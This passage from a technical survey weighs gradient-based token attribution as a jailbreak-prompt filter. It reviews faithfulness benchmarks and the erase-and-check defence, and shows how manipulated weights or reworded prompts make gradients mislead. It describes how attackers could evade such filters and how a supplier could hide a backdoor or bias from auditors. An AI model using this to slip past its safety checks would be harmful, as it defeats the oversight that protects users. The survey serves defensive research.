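Most of the work above used classifiers. Recent studies have tested models that generate text one token at a time, the kind a filter would protect, and have found new problems with the tests. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined two "soft" measures meant to be gentler than removing all the top tokens at once. These measures treat each token's score as a probability. In the sufficiency version, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of keeping its embedding, and otherwise the test sets the embedding to zero. The test then measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved.

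A method can do better just by giving higher scores. Suppose one method scores four tokens 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Both give the tokens the same relative importance, but the first keeps 1.6 tokens on average and the second only 0.8. Because the first keeps more of the text, the model's output changes less, and the method looks more faithful.

This had a large effect. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients kept between 18 and 21. On the uncorrected sufficiency measure, where higher is better, random scores ranked as better explanations than all three gradient methods, with 0.132 against 0.086 to 0.089.

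Huang and Chan's control is to raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π.

This preserves the order of the tokens and makes every method keep the same expected share of the text. In the example above, an α of about 0.54 raises the second method's average from 0.2 to 0.4, the same as the first's. Huang and Chan then vary π from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

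With this control, gradient scores were good at choosing which tokens to keep but much worse at choosing which to remove. Across three models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Mistral 7B) and five datasets, gradient times input beat random scores in 14 of 15 comparisons on sufficiency, but in only 8 of 15 on removal. On the 70B model, it averaged 0.372 for removal, slightly below the 0.377 for random scores. In the example curves that Huang and Chan show for short film reviews, some methods beat random scores only once the test removed about 60% of the text, whereas Token Highlighter weakens 25%.

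Attention may be part of the reason. Huang and Chan repeated the test on the two smaller models with attention frozen in the pattern it had for the full text. Gradient times input then beat random scores at removal in 9 of 10 comparisons, up from 6 of 10 when attention could adjust. This fits the self-repair that Edin and colleagues described, in which attention shifts to another token that has the same effect. A filter doesn't freeze attention, so the 6 of 10 result is the relevant one for filtering.

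### A study with the opposite pattern

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, tested the same three gradient methods on six models. Their results for keeping and removing tokens went in the opposite direction from the earlier ones. They set the embeddings of the chosen tokens to zero and measured how the probability of the correct next token changed. The table shows how often gradient times input beat a random ranking in each study.

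| Study | Keeping the top tokens | Removing the top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Chan | 14 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Jantsch and colleagues | 2 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The choice of models can't fully explain the difference in results, because both studies include Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Mistral 7B. But the tests also differ. Huang and Chan erase tokens at random, with probabilities set by the scores, and measure the change across all possible next tokens. Jantsch and colleagues erase the top-ranked tokens outright and look at one next token. Neither approach is obviously wrong, so choosing a filter's score based on either study alone would be unwise.

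Jantsch and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, which belongs to the model family on which both text filters did best. The table shows areas under the curves for three tasks: completing factual statements, answering questions about a passage, and judging film reviews. A smaller area is better when the top tokens are removed, and a larger area is better when only the top tokens are kept.

| Ranking | Facts, removed | Facts, kept | Questions, removed | Questions, kept | Reviews, removed | Reviews, kept |
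|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.2 | 20.6 | 23.7 | 25.0 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| Plain gradient | 12.1 | 18.8 | 16.9 | 15.6 | 55.2 | 63.9 |
| Gradient times input | 11.3 | 20.3 | 14.7 | 17.2 | 69.4 | 50.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6 | 25.3 | 9.9 | 26.1 | 52.3 | 68.2 |

Removing the tokens that plain gradients ranked highest had a larger effect than removing random ones on all three tasks, which is mildly encouraging for Token Highlighter. The results are worse for RID, because keeping the top tokens by gradient times input preserved less of the probability than keeping random ones on every task. However, these areas include points where very little of the prompt is left, and RID deletes far less than that.

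Integrated gradients beat random selection in all six columns. When Jantsch and colleagues combined removal and keeping into one score, integrated gradients beat random selection in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and plain gradients in only 3. Liu and colleagues' less favorable results for integrated gradients came from removing only the top 5% to 20% of tokens, mostly in smaller models, which may explain some of the disagreement. (Jantsch and colleagues ran each experiment once, and were proposing a rival method that beat all of these on most tasks.)

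### Which question the test answers

Generated replies raise another difficulty, because each new word depends on the words the model has already generated. Nguyen argues that attributions for such models have no fixed meaning until one sets out an "attribution contract", which specifies which quantity the scores explain, what is held fixed, which output is being explained, how the model generates it, and which tokens can receive credit.

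A filter has to act before the reply exists, so it can remove only prompt tokens. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B as it answered 120 short questions. On average, 29% of the attribution went to the words the model had already generated, 25% to the question, 10% to the system prompt, and 36% to chat-formatting tokens. When Nguyen held the generated words fixed and attributed only to the prompt, nearly half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed.

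In Nguyen's erasure tests, the integrated gradients rankings beat random ones for 91% of the generated tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. A useless ranking would manage about 50%, so this is good evidence that integrated gradients find tokens that matter to the next word. But the rankings included the model's own earlier words, so a filter that can act only on the prompt might do less well. The percentages also don't measure how large the wins were.

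Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, tested longer answers with several reasoning steps. They used two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and erased whole sentences by replacing them with end-of-text tokens. Among four basic methods, integrated gradients did worst in seven of the eight settings in their main results. However, two of the other three methods calculate their scores by making the same replacement, which gives them an advantage in this test.

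Walker and Ewetz also checked the methods without erasing anything. They had inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems, so they knew which sentences the answer required, and they measured how many of those received a roughly equal share of the credit. On both Qwen models, integrated gradients ranked first of the four methods on this measure but last in the erasure test on the same problems. So a method can spread credit sensibly over the necessary text and still predict poorly what happens when some of that text is removed.

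### From a lower probability to a refusal

Benchmarks report averages over ordinary inputs, which can hide large differences between kinds of text. In the study by Joshi and colleagues, masking the words that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered Mistral's accuracy by 27% on negative reviews but only 8% on positive ones. The team's own method lowered it by 18% on negative reviews and 22% on positive ones, so integrated gradients did better on negative reviews and worse on positive ones. If the ranking of methods can reverse between two kinds of review, results on either kind are weak evidence about jailbreaks.

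Jailbreaks also complicate the objection that erasure makes text unnatural. An ordinary review becomes less natural as it loses words, and a fluent jailbreak is similar. But a request with a gibberish suffix is already unnatural, and removing part of the suffix may bring it closer to the text on which the model learned to refuse. Erasure results on ordinary text are weak evidence of how a model will treat either kind of jailbreak after words are removed.

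Another gap is that benchmarks score the model's original output. Nguyen notes that measuring the probability of the original reply is different from generating a new one, and that only the latter shows what a user would receive. Suppose a model begins its reply to a jailbreak with one particular agreeable sentence 60% of the time, a different agreeable sentence 30% of the time, and a refusal 10% of the time. After filtering, those figures are 10%, 80% and 10%. An erasure test on the first sentence would give a comprehensiveness score of 0.50, which looks like a success even though the model still refuses only 10% of the time.

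Long replies make this worse. If a filter lowers the probability of each token in a 100-token reply by just 5%, the probability of the whole reply falls to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of its original value. The model might still give the same harmful information in slightly different words. For a filter, the relevant change is

P(refusal | filtered prompt) − P(refusal | original prompt),

and none of these benchmarks measures it.

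The studies also erase text in different ways. The table lists the gradient methods each study included in its erasure tests. Gradient SHAP uses gradients to approximate Shapley values.

| Study | Gradient methods | Models | What replaces erased text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Chan | Plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B | Zero vectors (soft measures) |
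| Jantsch and colleagues | Plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Qwen2.5 32B, Mistral 7B, GPT-2 Large | Zero vectors |
| Walker and Ewetz | Integrated gradients | Llama 3 3B and 8B, Qwen 3 4B and 8B | End-of-text tokens |
| Shilpika and colleagues | Gradient times input, gradient SHAP | Six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters | Other tokens |
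| Joshi and colleagues | Integrated gradients | Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B, all trained further as classifiers | Whitespace |

RID deletes tokens. Token Highlighter multiplies their embeddings by 0.3 or 0.5, and its results changed sharply when that factor changed by much less than the drop from 0.3 to 0. Gradient Token Masking uses zero vectors, but on image tokens, which none of these studies tested.

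### What carries over

Still, an erasure test is closer to filtering than a planted-answer test or a comparison with human judgment, because it measures the effect of removing tokens, which is what the filter does. If removing a ranking's top tokens works no better than removing random ones, using the filter's own model and removal method, there is little reason to compute gradients for the filter.

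Benchmark scores on ordinary text also help predict how much a filter will harm legitimate users, but a good score can mean more harm. For Token Highlighter, the fall from 0.90 to 0.30 in the example at the start of this section would harm a legitimate user if the prompt were an ordinary question. For RID, good sufficiency on ordinary text is desirable because it means the model can work without the deleted tokens.

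An erasure test for a filter would use attack prompts as well as ordinary ones, alter the same share of tokens in the same way as the filter, and count refusals in newly generated replies. It would also alter an equal number of random tokens for comparison. Hu and colleagues' experiment with random tokens comes close to this, although they counted harmful answers instead of refusals. Their experiment is more informative about Token Highlighter than any general benchmark.

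A filter could also run an erasure test on each incoming prompt and use the measured effects in place of gradients. The erase-and-check defense does something similar by running a safety check on many partly erased versions of a prompt. But this kind of testing is slow. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, Huang and Chan needed 0.63 seconds per review for gradient times input and 45.2 seconds for a method that zeroes each token's internal representation in turn. In a standard deletion test on three classification datasets, deleting tokens based on the slower method's scores changed the model's answer 28.6% of the time on average, compared with 26.5% for gradient times input and 23.1% for random scores.

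## Can a model or a prompt be built so that its gradients mislead?

Most of the errors described so far are unintentional. Someone who wants gradients to mislead can alter the model's weights, if they supply the model, or the text, if they write the input.

An operator that trains its own model and filters users' prompts only has to worry about the prompts, because users can't change the weights. Someone who downloads a model, or audits one that another company built, has to worry about the weights. An operator that runs a filter on a downloaded model faces both risks. A malicious supplier would find misleading gradients more useful for hiding a backdoor from defenses that use gradients to find the trigger. It wouldn't need to mislead a jailbreak filter, since it could train the model to comply with harmful requests.

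### A second network that takes over the gradients

Wang and colleagues trained a network, which they call a facade, to give nearly the same score to every class and to have large gradients on tokens they chose, such as the first token of the text. They then merged it with an ordinary BERT-based text classifier so that the two networks' scores are added together. The facade hardly affects which class the merged model predicts, because it adds almost the same amount to each class's score, but its gradients dominate those of the original classifier.

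The original classifier identified the sentiment of film reviews correctly 92.7% of the time and the merged one 92.8%, and the two gave the same answer on 99% of the examples. But gradient times input ranked the first token highest in 8.3% of the examples before the merger and 99.5% after. The table shows this percentage for four tasks and three methods, including SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the input.

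| Task | Gradient times input, before | After | SmoothGrad, before | After | Integrated gradients, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.3 | 99.5 | 7.9 | 98.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.6 | 98.3 | 1.1 | 97.1 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.5 | 49.0 | 0.4 | 62.7 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Biographies | 5.8 | 97.4 | 6.4 | 87.9 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

The manipulation was weakest on questions about a passage, where it could also reduce accuracy. A facade that put large gradients on common function words lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 77.0% to 73.4%.

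Filters that target high-scoring tokens and filters that delete low-scoring ones would both be vulnerable. Wang and colleagues also tried a method that replaces the token with the largest gradient norm, the score that Token Highlighter uses, and on the merged sentiment model it typically chose the first token. They then tested the function-word facade on input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the lowest-scoring word. Function words made up 21.7% of what was left of the film reviews with the original model, and 61.5% with the merged one. A filter that deletes low-scoring tokens would also tend to keep function words and delete content words.

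Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline, barely changed. On the facade alone, they ranked the first token highest in every sentiment example, so the facade's attributions were evidently too small to outweigh the original's. Wang and colleagues then trained the original classifier further to have small gradients before merging it. This raised the figure for integrated gradients from 2.8% to 47.8% on sentiment, but only from 2.5% to 5.6% on sentence pairs.

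Someone might build a model with misleading gradients to hide its bias. In the biographies task, which was to tell surgeons from physicians, Wang and colleagues skewed the training data so that the classifier would rely on gender. Gradient times input gave gender pronouns 15% more attribution than the average token in the original model, but 56% less in a merged model. An auditor who used this score would probably miss the bias, though integrated gradients still revealed it.

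All of these models were fairly small classifiers. Wang and colleagues didn't test models that generate text, so it is unclear how well a facade would work on a chat model with billions of parameters.

### Why the same outputs allow different slopes

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores. Suppose the original network's difference is 4 and the facade adds 0.01. The probability of the winning class goes from 98.20% to 98.22%, which nobody would notice. But if the facade's small contribution changes very quickly as the input changes, it can still dominate the gradient. (A facade that gave exactly equal scores to every class for all inputs would add nothing to the gradient of the loss, so it has to be slightly uneven.)

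A function can be tiny everywhere and still be very steep. Take a model f(x) = 2x and add a small, rapid oscillation:

g(x) = 2x + ε sin(x/ε²).

The added term is never larger than ε, but its slope, (1/ε) cos(x/ε²), reaches 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, the outputs of f and g never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of g varies between −98 and 102. With ε = 0.001, the outputs differ by at most 0.001 and the slopes by up to 1,000. Even a careful check of the outputs therefore puts almost no limit on the slopes.

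Gradient times input greatly overestimates the effect of x on g. At a point near x = 1 where the slope is at its maximum, it gives about 102, but setting x to 0 lowers the output by only about 2. Integrated gradients give the right answer because the steep rises and falls cancel along the path, leaving an average slope of about 2.

Integrated gradients held up because they average gradients over many points. Wang and colleagues give a different explanation, that integrated gradients assign the same attributions to any two models with the same outputs on all inputs. But this is also true of ordinary gradients, which depend only on the function and not on how a network computes it, so it doesn't explain why integrated gradients held up.

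The protection isn't complete, however. Consider two inputs, a and b, both equal to 1, a baseline of zero, and the added term

ε sin((a − b)/ε²).

Along the straight path from the baseline, a and b are always equal, so the term is always 0. But at every point on the path, its slope is 1/ε with respect to a and −1/ε with respect to b. With ε = 0.01, integrated gradients therefore adds 100 to the attribution of a and subtracts 100 from that of b, although the term can never change the output by more than 0.01. Completeness doesn't prevent this because the two errors add up to zero.

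Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove a more general result about data that fill only a small part of the input space. Photographs, for example, are a small fraction of all possible pixel arrays, most of which look like noise. If the data vary in only d independent directions within a space of D dimensions, a classifier's outputs on the data determine its slopes in those d directions but not in the other D − d. For any classifier with bounded slopes, there is another that gives the same outputs on all the data but whose gradients match almost any chosen pattern. The mean squared error between the gradients and the pattern is at most d/D, once both are scaled to a standard range.

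Their simplest example is a bank that decides on loans with a weight of 0.9 on the applicant's gender and 0.1 on income. The gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, the taxes paid, which are always 40% of income, and adds this term to the score:

1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes).

The term is zero for every real applicant, so the model's decisions stay the same. But the weights are now 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1000 on taxes, so the model seems to rely almost entirely on income and taxes.

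Anders and colleagues also did this with image classifiers, training altered versions whose explanations looked like the number 42 whatever the picture. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single altered model fooled ordinary gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients did worse than in most of Wang and colleagues' tests, probably because Anders and colleagues trained the whole network to produce the misleading explanation.

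Training on text may constrain gradients even less than training on images does. A language model normally receives only the embeddings of actual tokens, which are isolated points, so training never tests the model's output at the points right around them. The erasure tests show that an honestly trained model's gradients still often contain useful information, presumably because ordinary training tends to produce fairly smooth functions. But a supplier who wants misleading gradients has a lot of freedom to create them.

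### Changing an image but not its label

Wang and colleagues consider changes to the input unrealistic in many settings, such as when a regulator audits a particular decision. But with a prompt filter, the attacker writes the input and can't change the model.

Research on this began with images. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered pictures too slightly for people to notice, without changing the predicted label. In one example, the region rated most important moved from a truck to a cloud above it. Across 512 pictures, even small random changes left less than 30% overlap, on average, between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after, with each of the three methods tested, including integrated gradients. Deliberate changes had a much larger effect, and integrated gradients were the hardest to change.

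Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient in these cases correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original picture and the altered one. The sensitivity itself differs greatly between the two. This defends the method mathematically, but a filter using it would still act on a ranking that the attacker had rearranged.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues showed that an attacker can even choose the new explanation in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019). They altered a picture of a dog so that its explanation looked like the one for a picture of a cat, and altered another picture so that its explanation spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". In their main experiments, with 100 pictures for each of six explanation methods, the predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

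Their explanation is curvature. Inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface keeps the output constant, but if the surface bends, the gradient turns. In two dimensions, suppose the surface is a circle of radius r. A step of length s around it turns the gradient by s/r radians, so a step of 0.1 turns it by about 6 degrees if the radius is 1 and about 57 degrees if the radius is 0.1. If the gradient pointed entirely along the first coordinate before the 57-degree turn, its entries would now be in the ratio 0.54 to 0.84, and the second coordinate would rank higher.

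Dombrowski and colleagues prove a bound of this form for networks with a smooth version of ReLU. If n is the gradient scaled to length 1, then

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q),

where λ is the largest curvature of the surface near the two inputs p and q, and d(p, q) is the distance between them along the surface. ReLU itself has a sharp corner, where the curvature is infinite. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it, the output of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces, so the gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the edges. Llama-type language models use smooth functions in place of ReLU and don't have these corners, but a smooth surface can still bend sharply.

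### Changing the words of a text

Explanations for text are fragile, as they are for images, even though text is discrete and an attacker who types a prompt can't move an embedding by a tiny amount. Ghorbani and colleagues had suggested making inputs discrete as a possible defense for images.

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, replaced some words in a text with similar ones without changing the predicted class. They tested six kinds of network, three of them Transformers, on five datasets, including news articles and film reviews. They calculated the correlation between the words' importance scores before and after the replacement, where 1 means the pattern of scores is the same and 0 means the old scores don't help to predict the new ones. In a news item about a proposed military base, the correlation for integrated gradients was −0.07,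 while the classifier's confidence only went from 0.99 to 0.97. In a short film review, the correlation was 0.18.

Those two examples were chosen as illustrations, but deliberate replacements lowered the correlation much more than random ones did for every dataset, network and method in the study. No network was clearly more resistant than the others when the explanation came from gradients or integrated gradients. The study's gradient score sums the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so it is closely related to Token Highlighter's gradient norm.

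An attacker doesn't necessarily need access to the model. Word replacements that Ivankay and colleagues found using one network also disrupted the explanations of other networks. With about 10% of words replaced, some of these transferred attacks lowered the correlation by roughly 0.4 more than random replacements did, although attacking the target network directly worked considerably better.

These results probably overstate the danger to filters in some ways. The replacements don't always preserve the meaning. In the news item, for example, one politician's name became another's. Some change in the words' scores is also reasonable when the words themselves change. And a classifier with two to five classes can easily make the same prediction after the words change, whereas a jailbreak has to keep drawing a harmful answer from a chat model, which may depend on the jailbreak's exact wording.

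However, Token Highlighter weakens a quarter of the tokens, so an attacker could defeat it by keeping the important parts of the attack out of that quarter, without scrambling the whole ranking. An average correlation doesn't measure how hard this would be.

### Few tests on large language models

There is little direct evidence on whether attackers can make gradients mislead in large language models. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that work on text had mostly applied gradient methods to models like BERT, and that these methods had not yet been as successful on modern language models as researchers wanted. Several of the erasure studies have since applied them to larger models, but without testing attacks.

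Two papers from 2026 test whether attributions in language models are stable. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues argue that rewording an instruction or reordering retrieved documents can shift attribution scores without changing the output, and they blame redundancy. Their experiments mainly compare their own method with ones that remove parts of the text, so they aren't much evidence about gradients. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* tested stability on Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium by adding random noise to the embeddings and by switching sentences between the active and passive voice. Its method was more stable than the others it tested, but neither test is a good substitute for a deliberate search for the worst case.

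*AttnTrace* (2025) comes closer to an adversarial test, though with attention instead of gradients. It traces a model's output back to malicious passages by measuring how much attention they receive. The paper also tests an attack that optimizes passages to produce the malicious output while receiving little attention. Even when attention was measured in only one layer, which favors the attacker, it was difficult to lower it enough to avoid detection. This suggests that it can be hard to hide an attack from an attribution method and keep it effective. However, a failed search doesn't prove that no such passage exists, and gradients may be easier to manipulate than attention.

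The clearest example of an attacker misleading gradients in a large generative model involves images. Zhang and colleagues found a weakness in the gradient of the first reply token. An attacker can exploit it by choosing a reply with an ordinary opening, without disguising any part of the picture.

Other recent work on manipulated explanations is also about images. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) altered pictures given to CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with captions. The predicted probabilities changed by at most 0.004, but the overlap between the most important regions before and after fell to between 0.45 and 0.87, where 1 means no change. However, these explanations came from comparing parts of the picture with the caption, not from gradients. *eXIAA* (2025) describes an attack on image explanations that needs no access to the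 model's weights, and mentions text only as a possible extension.

### What the remedies fix

Smoothing works well against altered images. Dombrowski and colleagues calculated the explanation on a copy of the network with its sharp corners rounded off, and kept the original network for predictions. This recovered the original explanation from manipulated images. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but took 10 to 50 times as much computation. Even when the attacker targeted the smoothing directly, both methods were considerably harder to fool than ordinary gradients.

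Smoothing did almost nothing against an altered model. SmoothGrad ranked the first token highest on 98.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentiment examples, almost as often as gradient times input did. Averaging over enough noisy copies of the input would cancel the rapid oscillation in the sine example, because its slope keeps changing sign. The facade's slopes were presumably steadier, or the average included too few copies.

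Integrated gradients make an attack harder but don't rule it out. They resisted most of Wang and colleagues' altered models, and Ghorbani and colleagues found them the hardest method to manipulate. But Anders and colleagues trained a model to make them misleading, and in Ivankay and colleagues' examples, replacing a few words rearranged the importance scores. Integrated gradients also require many gradient computations for each prompt.

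Based on their theorem, Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of an altered model's gradient that lies along the directions in which real data vary. In the loan example, this completely removes the effect of the bank's extra term. It also made the explanations of their image models much more robust, even when they trained a model specifically to defeat the remedy. But estimating those directions took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for a dataset of small pictures. Anders and colleagues leave language to future work, and it is unclear what the directions would be for text, since there is no continuous path of real inputs from one token to the next.

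Another approach is to train the model itself to have stable attributions. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) trains image classifiers with small weights, smoother functions than ReLU, and a penalty on curvature. The stronger the penalty, the less the explanations changed when the researchers added random noise to the pictures. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) instead trains for a stable ranking, which is closer to what a filter needs. A small shift in the scores can reverse the order of two tokens that score 0.50 and 0.49, but not two that score 0.90 and 0.10.

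Only someone who trains the model can use these methods, so they don't protect against a dishonest supplier. Someone who has downloaded a suspicious model could train it further to try to remove the manipulation. Wang and colleagues object that if the explanations then change, an auditor can't tell whether the original was manipulated or the extra training changed how the model works. This matters less to the operator of a filter, who can use the retrained model without having to prove anything about the old one.

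Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that are as different as possible. LIME and SHAP look only at a model's outputs, so misleading gradients don't affect them. But they test the model on unnatural inputs, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes models that mislead them by behaving differently on such inputs. Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether a single model could fool every kind of method at once.

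Agreement between methods is reassuring only if they can fail independently. Anders and colleagues altered one model in a way that made three gradient methods misleading at once, so agreement among those three would have meant very little. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added slight noise to pictures of handwritten digits and found that explanations from LIME and from occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and measures the effect, could change dramatically while the classifier's confidence barely changed. Two methods could therefore disagree even if the model was not built to mislead.

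For a downloaded model, the most useful second method is probably to remove tokens and measure how the output changes. In the sine example, gradient times input predicts an effect of 102, but the measured effect of removal is 2. A facade should produce the same kind of mismatch, since its own output is nearly constant and removing a token can't change it much. Saturation and redundancy also cause mismatches in models that nobody has manipulated, so a few mismatches aren't evidence of manipulation. But if the gradients pointed to the first token in 99% of texts and removing it almost never mattered, an auditor would have good reason to suspect the model.

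## What happens when the harm is not confined to a few tokens?

Even on a model that nobody has tampered with, a perfectly accurate importance score only identifies which tokens a filter should remove. Removing them stops an attack only if two conditions hold, which together make up the assumption of locality. The attack must depend on a small set of tokens, and the model or a separate checker must recognize the remaining request as harmful.

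Deleting a few tokens can expose an attack if it removes the disguise and leaves a request that the model refuses. This usually works on a harmful request with a gibberish suffix, because a safety-trained model refuses the plain request that remains. But if every sentence of a role-play supports the same fiction, no small deletion removes it. And if the harmful meaning comes from several innocent-looking sentences in combination, deleting one of them may leave text that nobody would refuse.

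RID also depends on locality, although it deletes the low-scoring tokens. At its recommended settings it removes at most 15% of a prompt, and that must be enough to disable the text that hides the harmful question.

### Trying many deletions

If locality holds, a defense doesn't need to know which tokens carry the attack, because it can try many deletions. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) builds its erase-and-check defense on this idea. The simplest version deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to the last d. It runs a safety checker on the full prompt and each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the checker flags any of them as harmful.

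Let P be a harmful request that the checker detects, and let α be any suffix of at most d tokens. Erase-and-check is guaranteed to reject P + α, because deleting the last |α| tokens leaves P.

The proof does not depend on how the attacker found the suffix, so it also covers suffixes that nobody has found yet. It also guarantees that the detection rate under attack is at least as high as the checker's accuracy on plain harmful requests, which researchers can measure without running an attack. The checker's accuracy was 92% with Llama 2, and 100% on 120 test requests with DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the purpose.

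The number of deletions to check rises steeply if the added tokens can be anywhere. For a 100-token prompt and an attack of up to 20 tokens, there are 20 possible deletions if the attack is at the end, about 1,800 if it is a single block in an unknown place, and more than 10²⁰ if its tokens are scattered. On harmless prompts averaging about 14 tokens, checking every deletion of up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

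More checks also mean more false alarms. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, 21 checks will flag 19% of harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues did much better for suffixes, accepting at least 97% of harmless prompts, partly because they trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts. But when Hu and colleagues deleted blocks from anywhere in the prompt and used Vicuna itself as the checker, Vicuna's win rate on ordinary prompts fell from 77.2% to 21.1%.

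The guarantee covers only text that an attacker adds to a request the checker already flags as harmful. Kumar and colleagues leave open the case where the attacker changes the request itself, as fluent jailbreaks often do.

### Choosing the deletions by gradient

GradEC, a faster variant from the same paper, uses the checker's gradients to look for a good deletion. It multiplies the embedding of each token by a number mᵢ between 0 and 1, much as Token Highlighter does, but it adjusts these numbers over many steps to solve

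minimize Loss(checker(m₁x₁, …, mₙxₙ), "harmful").

Each step therefore moves the multipliers in a direction that should make the checker more likely to classify the prompt as harmful. GradEC then rounds every multiplier to 0 or 1, drops the tokens that round to 0, and runs the checker on the remaining text. If the checker classifies none of these versions as harmful, GradEC accepts the prompt.

Kumar and colleagues tested GradEC and two gradient-free variants on suffixes they optimized to fool DistilBERT. With 20-token suffixes, DistilBERT on its own detected none of the harmful requests.

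| Variant | How it chooses deletions | Harmful requests detected | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandEC | Checks a random 30% of the possible suffix deletions | Over 90% | Under 0.03 seconds |
| GreedyEC | Tries deleting each token, keeps the deletion that looks most harmful, and repeats nine times | Over 94% | Under 0.06 seconds |
| GradEC | Takes 100 gradient steps | 76% | Under 0.4 seconds |

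GradEC, the gradient variant, was the slowest and detected the fewest attacks. RandEC has an unfair advantage because it assumes that the attack is at the end of the prompt. GreedyEC is a better comparison because it doesn't make this assumption. It also measures the effect of each deletion instead of estimating it, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues give no such figure for GradEC, which searches for harmful-looking remainders and could well find some in harmless prompts.

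The guarantee doesn't extend to GradEC because the proof requires the defense to check P itself. A 15-token request with a 20-token suffix has 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, combinations of kept and deleted tokens, and GradEC checks around 100 of them. It may never reach the one that leaves P. It can also settle on fractional multipliers that the checker classifies as harmful but that round to a useless combination. RandEC and GreedyEC also lose the guarantee because they skip most deletions.

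### An audit with fluent jailbreaks

In an August audit, *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested erase-and-check on attacks without a suffix. They ran 100 fluent jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Their version of erase-and-check deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt from the end, which came to about 40, 118 and 198 tokens on average.

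Deeper deletions did not expose more of these attacks, as they should have if the attacks were concentrated near the end. The attack success rate was 13.16% at all three depths, compared with 13.33% without a defense. In each of the 1,800 trials, the shortened versions of a prompt were either all safe (84.28% of trials) or all unsafe (15.72%). Pratap and colleagues predicted both patterns before looking at the data, and conclude that no contiguous part of these prompts carries the attack.

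That conclusion is too strong, because Pratap and colleagues deleted text only from the end. Many fluent jailbreaks put the framing first and the harmful request last, as many-shot jailbreaking does. Deleting from the end then removes the request and keeps the framing, so the test could miss an attack that depends on a single sentence near the beginning. They also call a jailbreak semantic only if it cannot be neutralized by removing a compact set of tokens, a definition that assumes much of what the experiment was meant to show.

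The all-or-nothing verdicts are also hard to interpret. Erase-and-check rejects a prompt if even one version is judged harmful, so if these verdicts came from the safety checker, it should have rejected every prompt whose versions were all unsafe. Yet Pratap and colleagues count 91 of those 283 trials as jailbreaks that the defense missed. The remaining 146 or so of the 237 successful jailbreaks came from trials in which every version counted as safe, apparently because the deletions never exposed a request that looked harmful.

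The nearly equal averages also hide some large changes in individual models:

| Model | ASR without a defense | ASR with erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 43% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% |

Four of the models refused every prompt without any defense, so erase-and-check had nothing to improve. On Granite and Phi-4, the number of successful attacks fell from 80 to 63 out of 200, which could be chance. Successful attacks rose on DeepSeek, but erase-and-check can't make a model more compliant because it either rejects a prompt or passes it on unchanged. The rise must have another cause, such as differences between runs or in how the auditors implemented the defense. With unexplained changes of this size, the results can't rule out a modest benefit.

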